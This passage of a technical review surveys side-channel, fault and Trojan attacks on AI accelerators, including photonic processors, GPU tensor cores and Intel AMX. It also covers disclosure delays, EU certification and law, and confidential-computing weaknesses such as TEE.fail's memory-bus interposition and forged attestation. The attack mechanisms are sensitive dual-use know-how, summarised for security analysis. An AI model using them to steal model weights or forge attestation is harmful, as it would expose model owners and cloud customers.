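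Some designs replace the electrical converter, which uses a lot of power, with a modulator divided into equal segments. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a weight of 4 switches on four segments. This could help an attacker. The numbers 3, 5 and 6 all have two 1-bits in binary, so an attacker who can only count 1-bits can't tell them apart. In the segmented modulator, they would switch on three, five and six segments, and if every segment draws the same power, each value would produce a different signal.

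After the detector, the results are in ordinary digital circuits again. In the design that Nishida and colleagues simulated, each new partial result is added to a running total, much as in the electronic chips whose weights attackers have recovered with correlation power analysis. But here 16 products arrive already added together, so the attacker would have to guess 16 weights at once, unless they could set most of the inputs to zero, as the team that attacked tensor cores did.

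Two customers sharing one mesh might also affect each other through heat. In the simulation by Marchisio and colleagues, switching on one heater created a temperature difference of 5°C between the two paths of a neighbouring interferometer whose own heater was off. By the same calculation as before, that shifts the neighbour's phase by about 23°, which could turn a share of 0.5 into roughly 0.3 or 0.7. A customer could learn something about the other customer's settings from drift in their own results. Designers can reduce the effect with wider spacing or insulating trenches, but these make the chip larger or its manufacture more complex.

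### Trojans, heat and flipped bits

Most of the published attacks on photonic processors aim to corrupt the output. In *SafeLight*, Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha (2024) simulated hardware Trojans that tamper with microrings. Interfering with 10% of the rings reduced the accuracy of image-recognition networks by 7.49% to 80.46%. The range is so wide that the share of rings attacked is, by itself, a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular network would lose. The team's best defences, also simulated, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

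An attacker could also disturb the light without a Trojan, by heating the mesh. Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast (2023), in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks*, describe a malicious circuit next to the mesh that heats itself up by doing heavy calculations. The heat spreads to the mesh and shifts the phase of the light. This may be the most worrying scenario for a shared machine, because the attacker might only need to run software. The team simulated several kinds of attack and found changes in the strength and phase of the output light, but did not demonstrate any on a real chip.

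Nishida and colleagues took a silicon chip with an optical switch and used the heater meant for fine adjustments to invert the switch completely, so that the light left by the wrong exit. This confirms that one heater is enough to reverse one switch. Heaters are designed to shift the phase of light, however, so the harder question is how an attacker would gain control of one. The team suggests heating the chip with a laser instead, which could target any point without touching the wiring, but they used only the heater in their measurement.

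Their results for a whole neural network come from simulation. They shifted one phase setting at a time by half a wavelength in the digit-recognition network, whose normal accuracy was 97.8%. A randomly chosen fault reduced accuracy to 93.8% on average, and the worst fault reduced it to 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker would gain a lot by finding the most damaging setting to shift. The title of the later version of the work, *PrometheusFree* (Nishida, Midoh and colleagues, 2026), refers to laser faults instead of the thermal faults in the first version's title.

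Most defences against electronic Trojans would fail on this hardware, according to Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues and to *SerIOS* (2023), a framework for securing combined optical and electronic systems. Both propose monitoring the output light instead. The chip records its response to some known inputs when it starts up, repeats those inputs later and raises an alarm if the response has changed. Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues call their version side-channel analysis, which here means detecting tampering rather than stealing secrets.

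They also say it detects any disturbance without overhead. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker could wait for the test to finish before interfering. Testing after every image would close most of that gap, but Nishida and colleagues calculate that checking the whole matrix each time would add 1.7% to the running time with a 16-by-16 mesh and 98% with a 64-by-64 one.

Their own detector avoids the separate tests. They train the network so that the first half of its outputs adds up to about the same as the second half, and treat an imbalance as a sign of attack. A fault that changes both halves equally would escape detection, so the chip runs the same input in three colours of light at once. A given setting delays each colour by a different amount, so a fault that balances in one colour is less likely to balance in all three.

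In simulation, the detector caught 88.7% of the wrong answers that faults caused, averaged over the fault locations, and 60.3% in the worst case. With a single colour it caught 86.6% and 59.7%, so the additional colours helped only slightly. The team accepted a 5% error rate on inputs with no attack. The paper calls these errors false negatives, but without an attack they can only be false alarms. At that rate, a car that processed 30 camera images a second would get an average of 1.5 false alarms a second and would need a further check before reacting.

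Lu and colleagues simulated an attack that changes a photonic processor's weights in electronic memory without touching the optics. Flipping the most significant bit of a weight changes it by half its range. In a 4-bit format, for example, −3 becomes 5. Flipping at most 100 bits reduced the average accuracy of an image classifier with 8-bit weights from 88% to about 33%. With 4-bit weights, accuracy fell only to about 76%, because the less precise network was less sensitive to flipped bits.

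Their defence stores a few of the most sensitive weights in the form the segmented modulator uses, a row of 1s whose length equals the weight, so one flipped bit changes the weight by only one step. If a check later finds that other weights have changed, the chip replaces them with typical values chosen in advance. This restored the average accuracy to 86.7% and used 2.4% more memory. Increasing the random noise in the hardware was much less useful, because it made the network less accurate without clearly slowing the attacker.

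This attacker already knows the model's weights and uses them to choose which bits to flip. Stealing the weights through a side channel could therefore be the first step towards corrupting them. Protecting against one of these attacks can also make the other easier. A row of 1s protects well against flipped bits, but it might make a weight easier to read from the chip's power draw.

### Is light harder to eavesdrop on?

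The light in a chip does not produce the radio emissions that a changing current does, so the antennas and probes that pick up leakage from GPUs should not detect it directly. This gives some support to the common argument that optical computing is secure because light is harder to intercept than an electrical signal. Nishida and colleagues cite earlier research proposing that optical logic circuits could resist attackers who try to measure the signals inside them. But those circuits perform logical operations, and a neural network processor has many electronic parts that the argument doesn't cover.

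Photonic processors also leak some light. The model by Marchisio and colleagues accounts for light lost at bends in its path. The industry organisation PhotonDelta says in *Can photonic chips be hacked* that attackers can capture light leaking from a chip's channels without breaking any connections. That is physically plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover a weight from the light, because an attacker would have to link each faint signal to a particular point in the calculation.

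A malicious circuit inside the chip, known as a hardware Trojan, could get a much stronger signal. *Exploiting Process Variations to Secure Photonic NoC Architectures from Snooping Attacks* (Chittamuru, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) studied optical networks that carry data between parts of a chip. Several colours of light share one channel, and each microring should pick up only its own. A Trojan can change the voltage on a ring so that the ring also copies data from neighbouring colours. The paper's defence increased the average delay by up to 14.2%. The paper did not study AI processors, but microring designs for AI also send several inputs through a shared channel in different colours, so a similar Trojan could probably copy those inputs.

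Optical systems can offer real secrecy when engineers design them for it. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (2024) describes a protocol for two parties, one that owns the weights and one that owns the data. The protocol classified handwritten digits with more than 96% accuracy while leaking less than 0.1 bits about each transmitted weight value and less than 0.01 bits about each data value. The weight figure is about a tenth of the lowest precision that deep learning needs. An earlier optical system, which lacked this protocol, sent a server's weights to the user's device as light. It protected the user's data but revealed the weights to the user. The newer system's secrecy comes from its protocol, so an ordinary photonic processor doesn't offer the same protection.

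The irregularities that make a photonic chip hard to calibrate may provide another kind of protection. Arnal Martínez and colleagues used them as a fingerprint from which a chip can generate a secret key on demand instead of storing it. When they gave their two processors the same settings, about 44% of the bits in the responses differed. After they corrected for the different starting phases, 29% still differed, about ten times the difference between repeated runs on one chip. Such a key could encrypt the stored weights, although, as with in-memory chips, encryption would not hide them during a calculation.

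### The missing measurements

In December 2026, three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no measured attack on the confidentiality of a photonic AI processor. The search terms combined photonic and optical neural networks with side channels, weight extraction, heater power and eavesdropping. The searches did not cover news reports, the medical database PubMed or leakage from lithium niobate specifically, and they may have missed paywalled journal articles.

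This supports what Mohammadi and colleagues say about photonic processors, but it doesn't show that the chips don't leak data. Few outside researchers own one, and a team that tried an attack and failed might never have published the result. The chips' converters and digital circuits are similar to those that leak in other accelerators, including the in-memory chip whose power draw revealed a brain scan. Photonic processors therefore probably leak some information, but there is no basis yet for estimating how many traces an attack would need or for judging whether it would work without opening the case.

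A simple first experiment could be to change one weight on a heat-tuned chip and measure the supply current, which would almost certainly change. Testing whether someone who doesn't know the other settings can recover that weight from the current would be much more informative.

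## How far security research trails the release of new chips

Q.ANT launched its first photonic processor in November 2024, and two years later nobody appears to have published a measurement of what it leaks. Tensor cores had been on sale for about nine years before anyone published an attack that extracted weights from them. Researchers contacted Intel about a leak in AMX within about four months of its launch, but the public didn't learn of the leak for another two years.

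| Chip | First sale | First report to vendor | First published leak | First fix | Time from sale to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA tensor cores | 2017 | No date found | March 2026 (weights) | None found | About 9 years |
| Google Edge TPU | 2019 | No date found | 2025 (architecture) | None found | About 6 years |
| BrainChip Akida | 2022 | None found | None found | None found | Nearly 5 years so far |
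| Intel AMX (power-gating leak) | January 2023 | May 2023 | July 2025 (timing) | June 2024, partial | 2.5 years |
| Q.ANT photonic processor | November 2024 | None found | None found | None found | 2 years so far |

For Akida and Q.ANT, the last column counts up to December 2026. The empty entries are hard to interpret because a vendor may have tested its chip privately and fixed problems before release, leaving no public record. A chip with few users also attracts few researchers, so it could leak badly for years without anyone noticing.

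### What the dates measure

The nine-year lag for tensor cores starts with the release of the Tesla V100, the first GPU that had them. But Horvath and colleagues attacked an RTX 4090 and a Jetson Orin Nano, which NVIDIA released in late 2022 and early 2023, so the lag for those products was about three years. The entry covers only weight extraction, because other teams had already published attacks that leaked coarser information from GPUs.

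In 2017, hardly anyone was looking for this kind of leak. Mohammadi and colleagues focused their literature search on 2020 to 2025 because most of the relevant research dates from those years. BarraCUDA, the attack on a GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, appeared in December 2023, and some of the same researchers published an attack on tensor cores 27 months later. Counting from BarraCUDA, when the basic method for GPUs existed, probably gives a fairer measure of how long the tensor core problem took than counting from 2017.

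Q.ANT's release date is also debatable. The company announced its "first commercial product" on 19 November 2024, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich switched on a Q.ANT server under a programme funded by the German research ministry, as the same magazine's *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor* reported in July 2025. But on 19 May 2026, 18 months after the launch, Q.ANT (2026) announced an agreement with the cloud provider IONOS, which it called its first commercial customer.

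The IONOS service is running only as a pilot. Elektronikpraxis' *Q.ANT und Ionos starten Pilotprogramm für photonisches Rechnen* (2026) reported on 12 November that selected users can work with a photonic processor in a German data centre. Q.ANT did not say in its announcements whether these users share a processor. If each has their own, there is no other customer on the chip to spy on. The pilot began less than a month ago, so it would be unfair to call security researchers late in testing it.

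Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues published their simulated attacks on photonic processors in September 2023, 14 months before Q.ANT launched its product. They studied how to disturb a silicon chip's results, but Q.ANT's chip uses lithium niobate, and its customers would also want to know whether it leaks their data.

Newer chips haven't been out long enough to have long delays, so the drop in published delays down the table, from nine years to six to two and a half, doesn't show that researchers are catching up. Another leak found in AMX in 2032 would have taken nine years to find, but today's figures can't include it. An average over published leaks would also leave out Akida and Q.ANT, whose delays are still growing.

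The dates therefore support part of what Mohammadi and colleagues claim. All five chips went on sale before outsiders published any of the leaks in the table. But five chips are too few, and their dates too uneven, to show that the lag in security research is growing.

### Finding a leak and telling the public

Kalyanapu and colleagues give an unusually detailed timeline for the AMX leak. They reported it to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed their findings. Lenovo released its firmware update in June 2024 and labelled it critical. The paper became public in July 2025.

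Publication came 30 months after launch. The team first reported to Intel about 4 months after launch, and its reports spanned 12 months. Lenovo released its update a month after the last report, and publication followed 13 months later. The team may not have had the whole attack ready in May 2023, so some of the later months were probably still spent on research. Even so, the wait for researchers to find the leak was a small part of the total.

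Google's researchers reported the Spectre processor flaw to Intel in June 2017, and it became public seven months later, in January 2018. For AMX, the time from report to public disclosure was 26 months. Kalyanapu and colleagues don't explain the longer delay, but academic review may account for some of it, since they presented the work at MICRO, a computer architecture conference, in 2025.

Keeping an attack secret for a long time can help customers if the vendor uses that time to prepare a fix. Lenovo released its update before the attack was public, but the update didn't stop an attacker on the same processor core. A company renting time on such a core had no public warning for more than two years after the first report. Kalyanapu and colleagues also observed the timing delays inside SGX enclaves, Intel's protected areas for sensitive programs, so customers who took the extra precaution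 of using them would have been just as unaware.

### The comparison with Spectre

Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that their discovery came unusually early. The Spectre attack exploits branch prediction, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need next. The team dates the key work on branch prediction to 1981, 37 years before researchers revealed Spectre in 2018. The gap was 51 years for the related Meltdown attack, which exploits a technique from 1967.

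The AMX attack, which exploits power gating, appeared at the same 2025 conference as ReGate, a proposal for switching off idle parts of AI accelerators. ReGate could cut an accelerator's power use by up to 32.8% while reducing its performance by only 0.5%. The team compares this timing to publishing Spectre in 1981, decades before its actual disclosure in 2018.

This comparison makes the AMX delay look too short. Intel had been selling processors with power-gated AMX units since 2023, and engineers had used power gating in other chips long before ReGate. Counting from first sale in both cases would be fairer. By that measure, the AMX leak still came to light much sooner, after two and a half years compared with about 22 for Meltdown, which affects Intel processors going back to 1995.

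There was also less to discover, because NetSpectre had shown in 2018 that the wake-up delay of AVX2, an older unit for processing several numbers at once, could be used to leak data over a network. Intel launched AMX more than four years later. Its engineers could have checked AMX for the same kind of delay before selling it, and perhaps they did, but Intel didn't document the delay for its customers.

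### Why it takes so long

Because documentation was lacking, the AMX researchers could identify power gating as the cause only after ruling out eight other explanations, including competition between programs and the processor fetching data in advance. The processor has only one counter for AMX activity, which records how many cycles the unit was busy. The team found that this was not enough to tell an attack from ordinary work.

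The experiments became easy to repeat once the team had published its code. Kalyanapu and colleagues say this takes 40 minutes, and the conference's reviewers verified the results. Much of the difficulty had been knowing where to look, so even a short description in Intel's manual of the power-saving stages might have saved months.

NVIDIA doesn't fully document its tensor cores either, which is one reason the attack on them dealt only with finished totals.

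The bigger obstacle with photonic processors is getting access to one. In September 2024, Q.ANT let people use a processor through the cloud, but they could only choose a picture of a handwritten digit for the chip to identify. A security researcher also needs to choose the weights and take measurements that reveal more than the chip's answer does.

Q.ANT released its programming tools to the public only in September 2026, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Launches World First Open-Source SDK For Photonic Computing*. The tools include a simulator that helps programmers write code, but it runs on an ordinary processor and has that processor's running time and power draw, so researchers can't use it to measure leakage from the photonic chip. The IONOS pilot now gives outsiders remote access to real hardware, where they can time their own programs but can't attach a probe.

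Neuromorphic chips have a similar problem. Intel has never put Loihi 2 on general sale and has offered it mainly to members of its research community since 2021. Partly for this reason, researchers have to rely on evidence from other hardware. Sorrentino and colleagues include an attack called MERCURY in their survey of neuromorphic security, but acknowledge that it targeted an ordinary NVIDIA accelerator. They also reason that because data-dependent switching leaks information in other low-power chips, it may do so in neuromorphic ones.

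Limited access can't fully explain the lag, though. Anyone could buy an Edge TPU cheaply from 2019, and NVIDIA has sold gaming cards with tensor cores since 2018. For these chips, the more likely reason is that too few people had the skills and equipment and thought neural networks were worth attacking.

Vendors also have little commercial reason to look for leaks if buyers compare chips mainly by speed and energy use. In its May 2026 announcement, Q.ANT advertised up to 30 times the energy efficiency of conventional processors and up to 50 times the performance per application, based on its own benchmarks. The announcement didn't mention security. After switching on its first server, the Leibniz centre planned to install more and set up a performance benchmark. The IONOS pilot is meant to show which AI applications benefit from computing with light.

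Marketing is only indirect evidence of what buyers want, and some may ask about security in private. But Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same priorities across AI hardware, saying that designers have historically built it for performance rather than resistance to side channels. These priorities can lead to leaks, as with power gating in AMX, which lowers the electricity bill customers see every month but gives away information without their noticing.

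A buyer who asked chipmakers about leakage would have trouble comparing their answers. Chipmakers have had a shared set of speed tests, MLPerf, since 2018. Encryption chips have established statistical tests for leakage, and Horvath and colleagues cite one that came out of a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. Neural networks have no agreed leakage test that would let a buyer compare a GPU with a photonic processor. One vendor could test whether an attacker can recover the network's architecture, another could test only whether an attacker can recover the weights, and both could say that their chip had passed.

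After someone finds a leak, customers may face another long wait for a fix. Kalyanapu and colleagues expect that properly fixing AMX will require hardware changes, which take years to reach the machines people use. Lenovo was able to release its partial fix 13 months after the first report because firmware can turn off an existing power-saving stage. NVIDIA couldn't use firmware to make a tensor core's registers draw the same power whatever numbers they hold. It would need new circuits, and many customers would keep using the old chips.

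AI agents may shorten the search for leaks. Much of the work on AMX consisted of timing the same instruction under different conditions, which suits a program that can run experiments unattended. But an agent can't examine a chip its user can't access, and it can't speed up the manufacture of corrected chips. If leaks are found faster without being fixed faster, customers could learn of more leaks that they can't close.

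### The case for waiting

Some delay in testing new chips may be sensible. The handwritten digits in Q.ANT's 2024 demonstration came from a public collection, so an attacker would have gained little by reading them. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and attacks like BarraCUDA take a lot of their time. Studying a photonic chip that a few research centres own would leave them less time for the GPUs that run most AI models.

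Early designs also change quickly. Q.ANT introduced a second generation in 2025, and an evaluation at the Leibniz centre found it up to 100 times as fast as the first. In November 2026 the company unveiled Gen 2+, which can perform one more mathematical operation in light, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. If a team had spent 2025 working out how many traces it takes to steal a weight from the first generation, its answer might already be obsolete.

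The history of tensor cores, however, is a good argument against waiting until a chip matters before testing its security, because there was no obvious moment at which researchers should have stopped waiting. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs, the first chips with tensor cores, and published its paper on the model in 2020. Within three years of their release, these chips therefore held a model that many companies would have liked to copy. The first published extraction of weights from tensor cores came almost six years after that.

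The time needed to fix hardware makes the lag in security research more harmful. Suppose a chip becomes worth attacking three years after its launch, and corrected hardware takes three years to reach customers. If researchers find a leak at launch, the corrected chips arrive just as attacks become worthwhile. If researchers start looking only at that point, customers are exposed for at least three years.

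New versions also keep more of the old design than the argument for waiting assumes. Gen 2+ builds on the 2025 processor and connects to a server in the same way. Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems that combine the two in the second half of 2027, so a leak in the 2025 processor would affect products not yet on sale. Intel introduced AMX in 2023 and still includes it in recent data-centre processors.

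How long researchers wait to test a new chip should depend on how much work the test takes. Spending months trying to extract every weight from a first-generation photonic chip would probably be a poor use of time. But researchers found the AMX leak by timing one operation after pauses of different lengths, and a user of the IONOS pilot could try the same now if its terms allow it. If a problem were found in December 2026, Q.ANT would have between 7 and 12 months before its combined systems are due. Lenovo's partial fix came 13 months after the first report to Intel, so Q.ANT might have time to change its software but probably not its chips.

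## What certification, law and vendor promises cover

Buyers who can't test a chip themselves may rely on a security certificate, the law or the manufacturer's promises. These mostly cover encryption keys, firmware and access to memory. A chip can satisfy all of them even if no one has tested whether its matrix unit leaks a model's weights.

### Security certificates

Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. The vendor lists what the product protects and against which threats, and a licensed laboratory checks those claims. One part of the evaluation, a vulnerability analysis called AVA_VAN, has five levels. At level 1, the laboratory looks for publicly known weaknesses and checks whether an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit them. At level 5, it assumes a highly capable attacker.

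The laboratory judges how capable an attacker must be by considering how long an attack takes and what skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. The BarraCUDA attack needed days of measurement, specialist equipment and a study of the GPU's machine code. A laboratory would probably rate this attack above the basic level, so a GPU that leaks weights this way could still pass at level 1.

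Even a high certification level doesn't show that a model's weights are protected if the vendor's list leaves them out. The laboratory could award level 5 for the protection of encryption keys without placing a probe over the matrix unit. A vendor could list the weights, but the laboratory would then have to decide what counts as a successful attack. That is harder for a model than for a key, because an inexact copy of a model can still be useful.

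FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, covers only the parts of a product that handle encryption. A related international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, sets out statistical tests for whether such a module leaks its keys through power use, electromagnetic radiation or timing. If an accelerator stored its weights in encrypted form, a FIPS laboratory could test the circuit that decrypts them, but the test would not cover the matrix unit, which would receive the weights unencrypted.

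Two other schemes, PSA Certified and SESIP, cover connected devices such as cameras and sensors. PSA Certified focuses on the root of trust, the part of a chip that stores keys and checks that the firmware is genuine. SESIP lets vendors choose from a catalogue of security functions, and resistance to physical attack is optional. For data centres, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, runs S.A.F.E., a programme in which approved security firms review a device's firmware.

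| Scheme | Who evaluates | Attacker considered | Is the accelerator's arithmetic in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratory | Basic to highly capable, depending on the level | Only if the vendor includes it |
| FIPS 140-3 | Accredited laboratory | Depends on the level | Only if it performs encryption |
| PSA Certified | Laboratory, except at the lowest level | Software attacks at level 2, physical attacks too at level 3 | Not normally |
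| SESIP | Laboratory, except at the lowest level | Depends on the vendor's choices | Only if the vendor includes it |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Approved security firm | Mainly someone exploiting flaws in firmware | Only the firmware that controls it |

These certificates still reduce the risk of theft. An attacker who can replace an accelerator's firmware may be able to copy the weights directly, which is far easier than recovering them from millions of traces. But a buyer concerned about side channels has to read the certificate's scope, because the level alone doesn't show which parts the laboratory tested.

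### Which EU class an AI accelerator falls into

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Products go into a default class unless their core function matches a category the law lists for stricter treatment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines these categories, and none of them mentions GPUs or AI accelerators.

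Two categories in Class I, the first of the stricter classes, could still apply. One covers processors that perform "central processing functions" and have security functions, such as encryption or secure key storage. Intel's server processors, which include AMX, should fit this description. The other covers application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular job, if they have security functions that help protect other products or services.

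A GPU or TPU that supports confidential computing might count as such an ASIC, though its manufacturer could argue that the chip's core function is arithmetic and the security features are secondary. The regulation offers some support for both positions, because a product can have extra functions and still belong to a category, but being able to perform a category's functions isn't enough to place it there. For example, a smartphone isn't legally classed as a password manager just because it contains one.

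AMD expects its processors and FPGAs with security features to be in Class I, but its list of expected classifications doesn't name its GPUs.

Class II is stricter and includes tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers designed to meet AVA_VAN level 2 or 3, but it has no category for ASICs. An AI chip that counts as an ASIC would apparently stay in Class I even if its manufacturer made it tamper-resistant.

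The classes depend on a chip's security features, not on how much it leaks or how sensitive its data is. Adding encryption to an accelerator could move it into a stricter class, while a photonic processor with no security functions would probably stay in the default one. This makes some sense for a law about products that other products rely on for security, but the least protected accelerators can get the lightest checks.

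The default class and Class I may also differ little in practice. Manufacturers can assess their own default products. According to European Commission slides (2025), they can do the same for Class I products if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. Class II products need an outside assessment.

### What the draft standards ask for

The main standard for Class I processors is still a draft. The proposal for it, BSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities*, covers chips that resist attacks through software or a network and "do not claim physical tamper-resistance". The Dutch standards body NEN (2026) lists the draft as providing assurance at AVA_VAN level 1 or making no AVA_VAN claim.

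An attack with a probe, like the one on tensor cores, would probably fall outside that scope. The AMX timing leak is harder to classify because its cause is physical but the attacker only runs software. The contents list of CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) has headings for isolation, secure storage, cryptography and tamper resistance, but none for side channels. The isolation section would be a natural place to require tests for timing leaks between programs.

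Another draft, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), covers attackers at AVA_VAN levels 2 and 3. ASICs and FPGAs will have their own standard, EN 50767, which the Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists as a project in *prSRPS EN 50767:2026* (2026). This could be the most important standard for dedicated AI chips.

The European Commission asked for the processor, ASIC and FPGA standards by 30 October 2026. CENELEC plans to publish the processor standard on 10 February 2027, ten months before manufacturers must comply with the law. A manufacturer that found a leak while applying the new standard might struggle to fix it in that time.

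### When manufacturers must act

Most of the law's duties apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). From then on, manufacturers must assess the security risks of every product the law covers, whatever its class, and take measures in proportion to those risks. This duty may help more against side channels than the classes do, because a company selling a chip for cameras can easily foresee that an owner might open the camera and attach a probe.

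The law also forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A weakness counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. The AMX leak might qualify, because an ordinary program can exploit it. The radio attack on a gaming card probably wouldn't, because the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each sum. Publishing a practical attack could therefore create a legal reason to fix the underlying weakness, but the ban doesn't cover leaks that remain unknown because nobody has looked for them.

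One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report any severe security incident and any vulnerability that malicious attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available.

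This duty would not have shortened the 26 months between the first report of the AMX leak to Intel and its publication unless someone had been using the leak against real victims, because a researcher's laboratory demonstration doesn't count. Real attacks may also go unnoticed, since an attack that only measures power or timing changes nothing on the victim's machine. The 24-hour deadline doesn't start until the manufacturer learns that an attacker has copied a model.

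Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty still applies to them. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives the example of a television that goes on sale in mid-2027. An ordinary bug fix in 2028 wouldn't make it subject to the main duties, but an update that turned it into a controller for other home devices would. By the same logic, millions of GPUs already in use could stay exempt from the main duties for the rest of their working lives.

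The law also leaves out much of cloud computing. It applies when a company puts a product on the market, and the Commission says that making something for the company's own use doesn't count. A TPU that Google keeps in its own data centres would therefore seem to be exempt, and standalone cloud services are exempt too. But remote data processing can count as part of a product that needs it to work. If a phone sends questions to its manufacturer's cloud for an AI feature, the law could cover the cloud software as part of the phone.

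The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts medical devices and cars that come under their own EU rules. Those rules would govern a certified medical scanner that used an in-memory chip like the one whose power draw revealed a brain scan.

Neither the UK's rules for connected consumer products nor the US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, requires anyone to measure what a chip leaks. The UK rules, in force since April 2024, ban easily guessed default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. The US bill is about checking where exported AI chips are.

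### What confidential computing protects

Cloud customers can also use confidential computing, which encrypts and isolates a workload so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) offer versions for whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA offers one for GPUs.

The customer needs some way to know that the protection is real before sending any data. Confidential computing provides this through remote attestation:

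1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If both are correct, the customer sends data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

A confidential GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor and provides its own signed report, which identifies the type of chip and the software running on it. The report includes a fingerprint of the software but no information about the chip's radio emissions, so a GPU that leaks a model's weights through those emissions would still produce a valid report.

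In *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google promises that confidential computing "cryptographically protects data in use". This is true of data in memory, but the chip multiplies unencrypted numbers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) review a Google AI service in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* and explain that calculating on encrypted data is still far too slow for AI models. They conclude that the hardware has to process unencrypted data and that users must trust the company that makes it.

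Customers of an ordinary cloud trust the provider and worry about other customers, but in confidential computing the provider is a potential attacker too. The talk slides for *SNPeek*, by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, illustrate this for confidential virtual machines. Physical leaks matter more in this setting because the provider has access to the building, the power supply and the inside of the server. Encryption doesn't necessarily hide timing, since the AMX delays also appear inside Intel's SGX enclaves.

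### TEE.fail and the limits of vendor promises

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on confidential computing. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record everything passing between them, a method that does not depend on power or radiation. The device uses off-the-shelf parts and costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

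The recorded data is encrypted, but the same value at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. If a location can hold only 0 or 1, an attacker who learns which result stands for 1 can recognise it there from then on. For data with few possible values, the attacker can build a dictionary of such matches. The team used what it saw in memory to extract secret keys, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

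A dishonest operator with a stolen attestation key can forge the processor's report. The team showed that this also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, because an attacker can run an AI workload without protection while the customer's checks still succeed. The attacker doesn't need to break the GPU's own encryption. If a model's owner trusts the forged report and sends the weights, the operator gets the whole model in readable form. Stealing a model this way is much easier than recovering its weights one at a time with a probe.

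TEE.fail followed two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) confirmed that TEE.fail extends WireTap to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. The fourth generation was the first to include AMX.

Neither Intel nor AMD treats such physical attacks as a failure of its product. Intel responded that TEE.fail doesn't change its "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

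Excluding physical attacks is a consistent position, since a manufacturer can't protect a processor from everything someone might do with it in a laboratory. But it conflicts with the most attractive reason to buy confidential computing, that customers don't have to trust the operator. Under this exclusion, they still have to trust the operator's staff not to attach anything to the server. The exclusion would cover a probe over the GPU as well as a device on the memory bus.

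NVIDIA gave similar replies about BarraCUDA and the Grace Hopper attack, but those replies concerned individual attacks and may not describe everything that NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to prevent.

Google makes a broader promise for Private AI Compute, a service that runs phones' AI features in Google's data centres. The Hacker News (2025) lists encrypted memory and limits on which parts of memory attached devices can reach as protections "against physical exfiltration". These make it harder to copy data out of memory, but they would not change the electromagnetic signal a TPU gives off during a multiplication.

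### An outside review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute in 2025, before the service's launch. The review is a good example of what outside experts check in an AI service that runs on special hardware. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation | 20 |
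| Hiding users' identities, public software log and other selected parts | 44 |
| Preparing the public report | 15 |

A phone's request first passes through a relay run by an outside company, Cloudflare or Fastly, to hide the phone's internet address from Google's servers. A server in Google's data centre then receives the request inside a hardware-protected area. A second server chooses a TPU system to run the model, and a third checks the answer before it goes back to the phone.

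Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational, meaning no immediate threat. Two of the medium findings were ways to exhaust a program's memory by sending it too much data. The third was a timing side channel in the relay system, not the TPU.

A phone has to complete several steps with Google's servers before it sends a request. If only one phone completes them just before a request arrives, an insider can guess whose request it is. The guess is much less reliable when thousands of phones connect at once, though someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents may still stand out.

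Google called this risk theoretical and said the number of users already adds enough noise to make such matching difficult. The consultants agreed that an attack would be hard to carry out, but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a single insider might be able to exploit it with little chance of detection. They also noted that encryption doesn't hide message length, and recommended that especially sensitive applications add padding.

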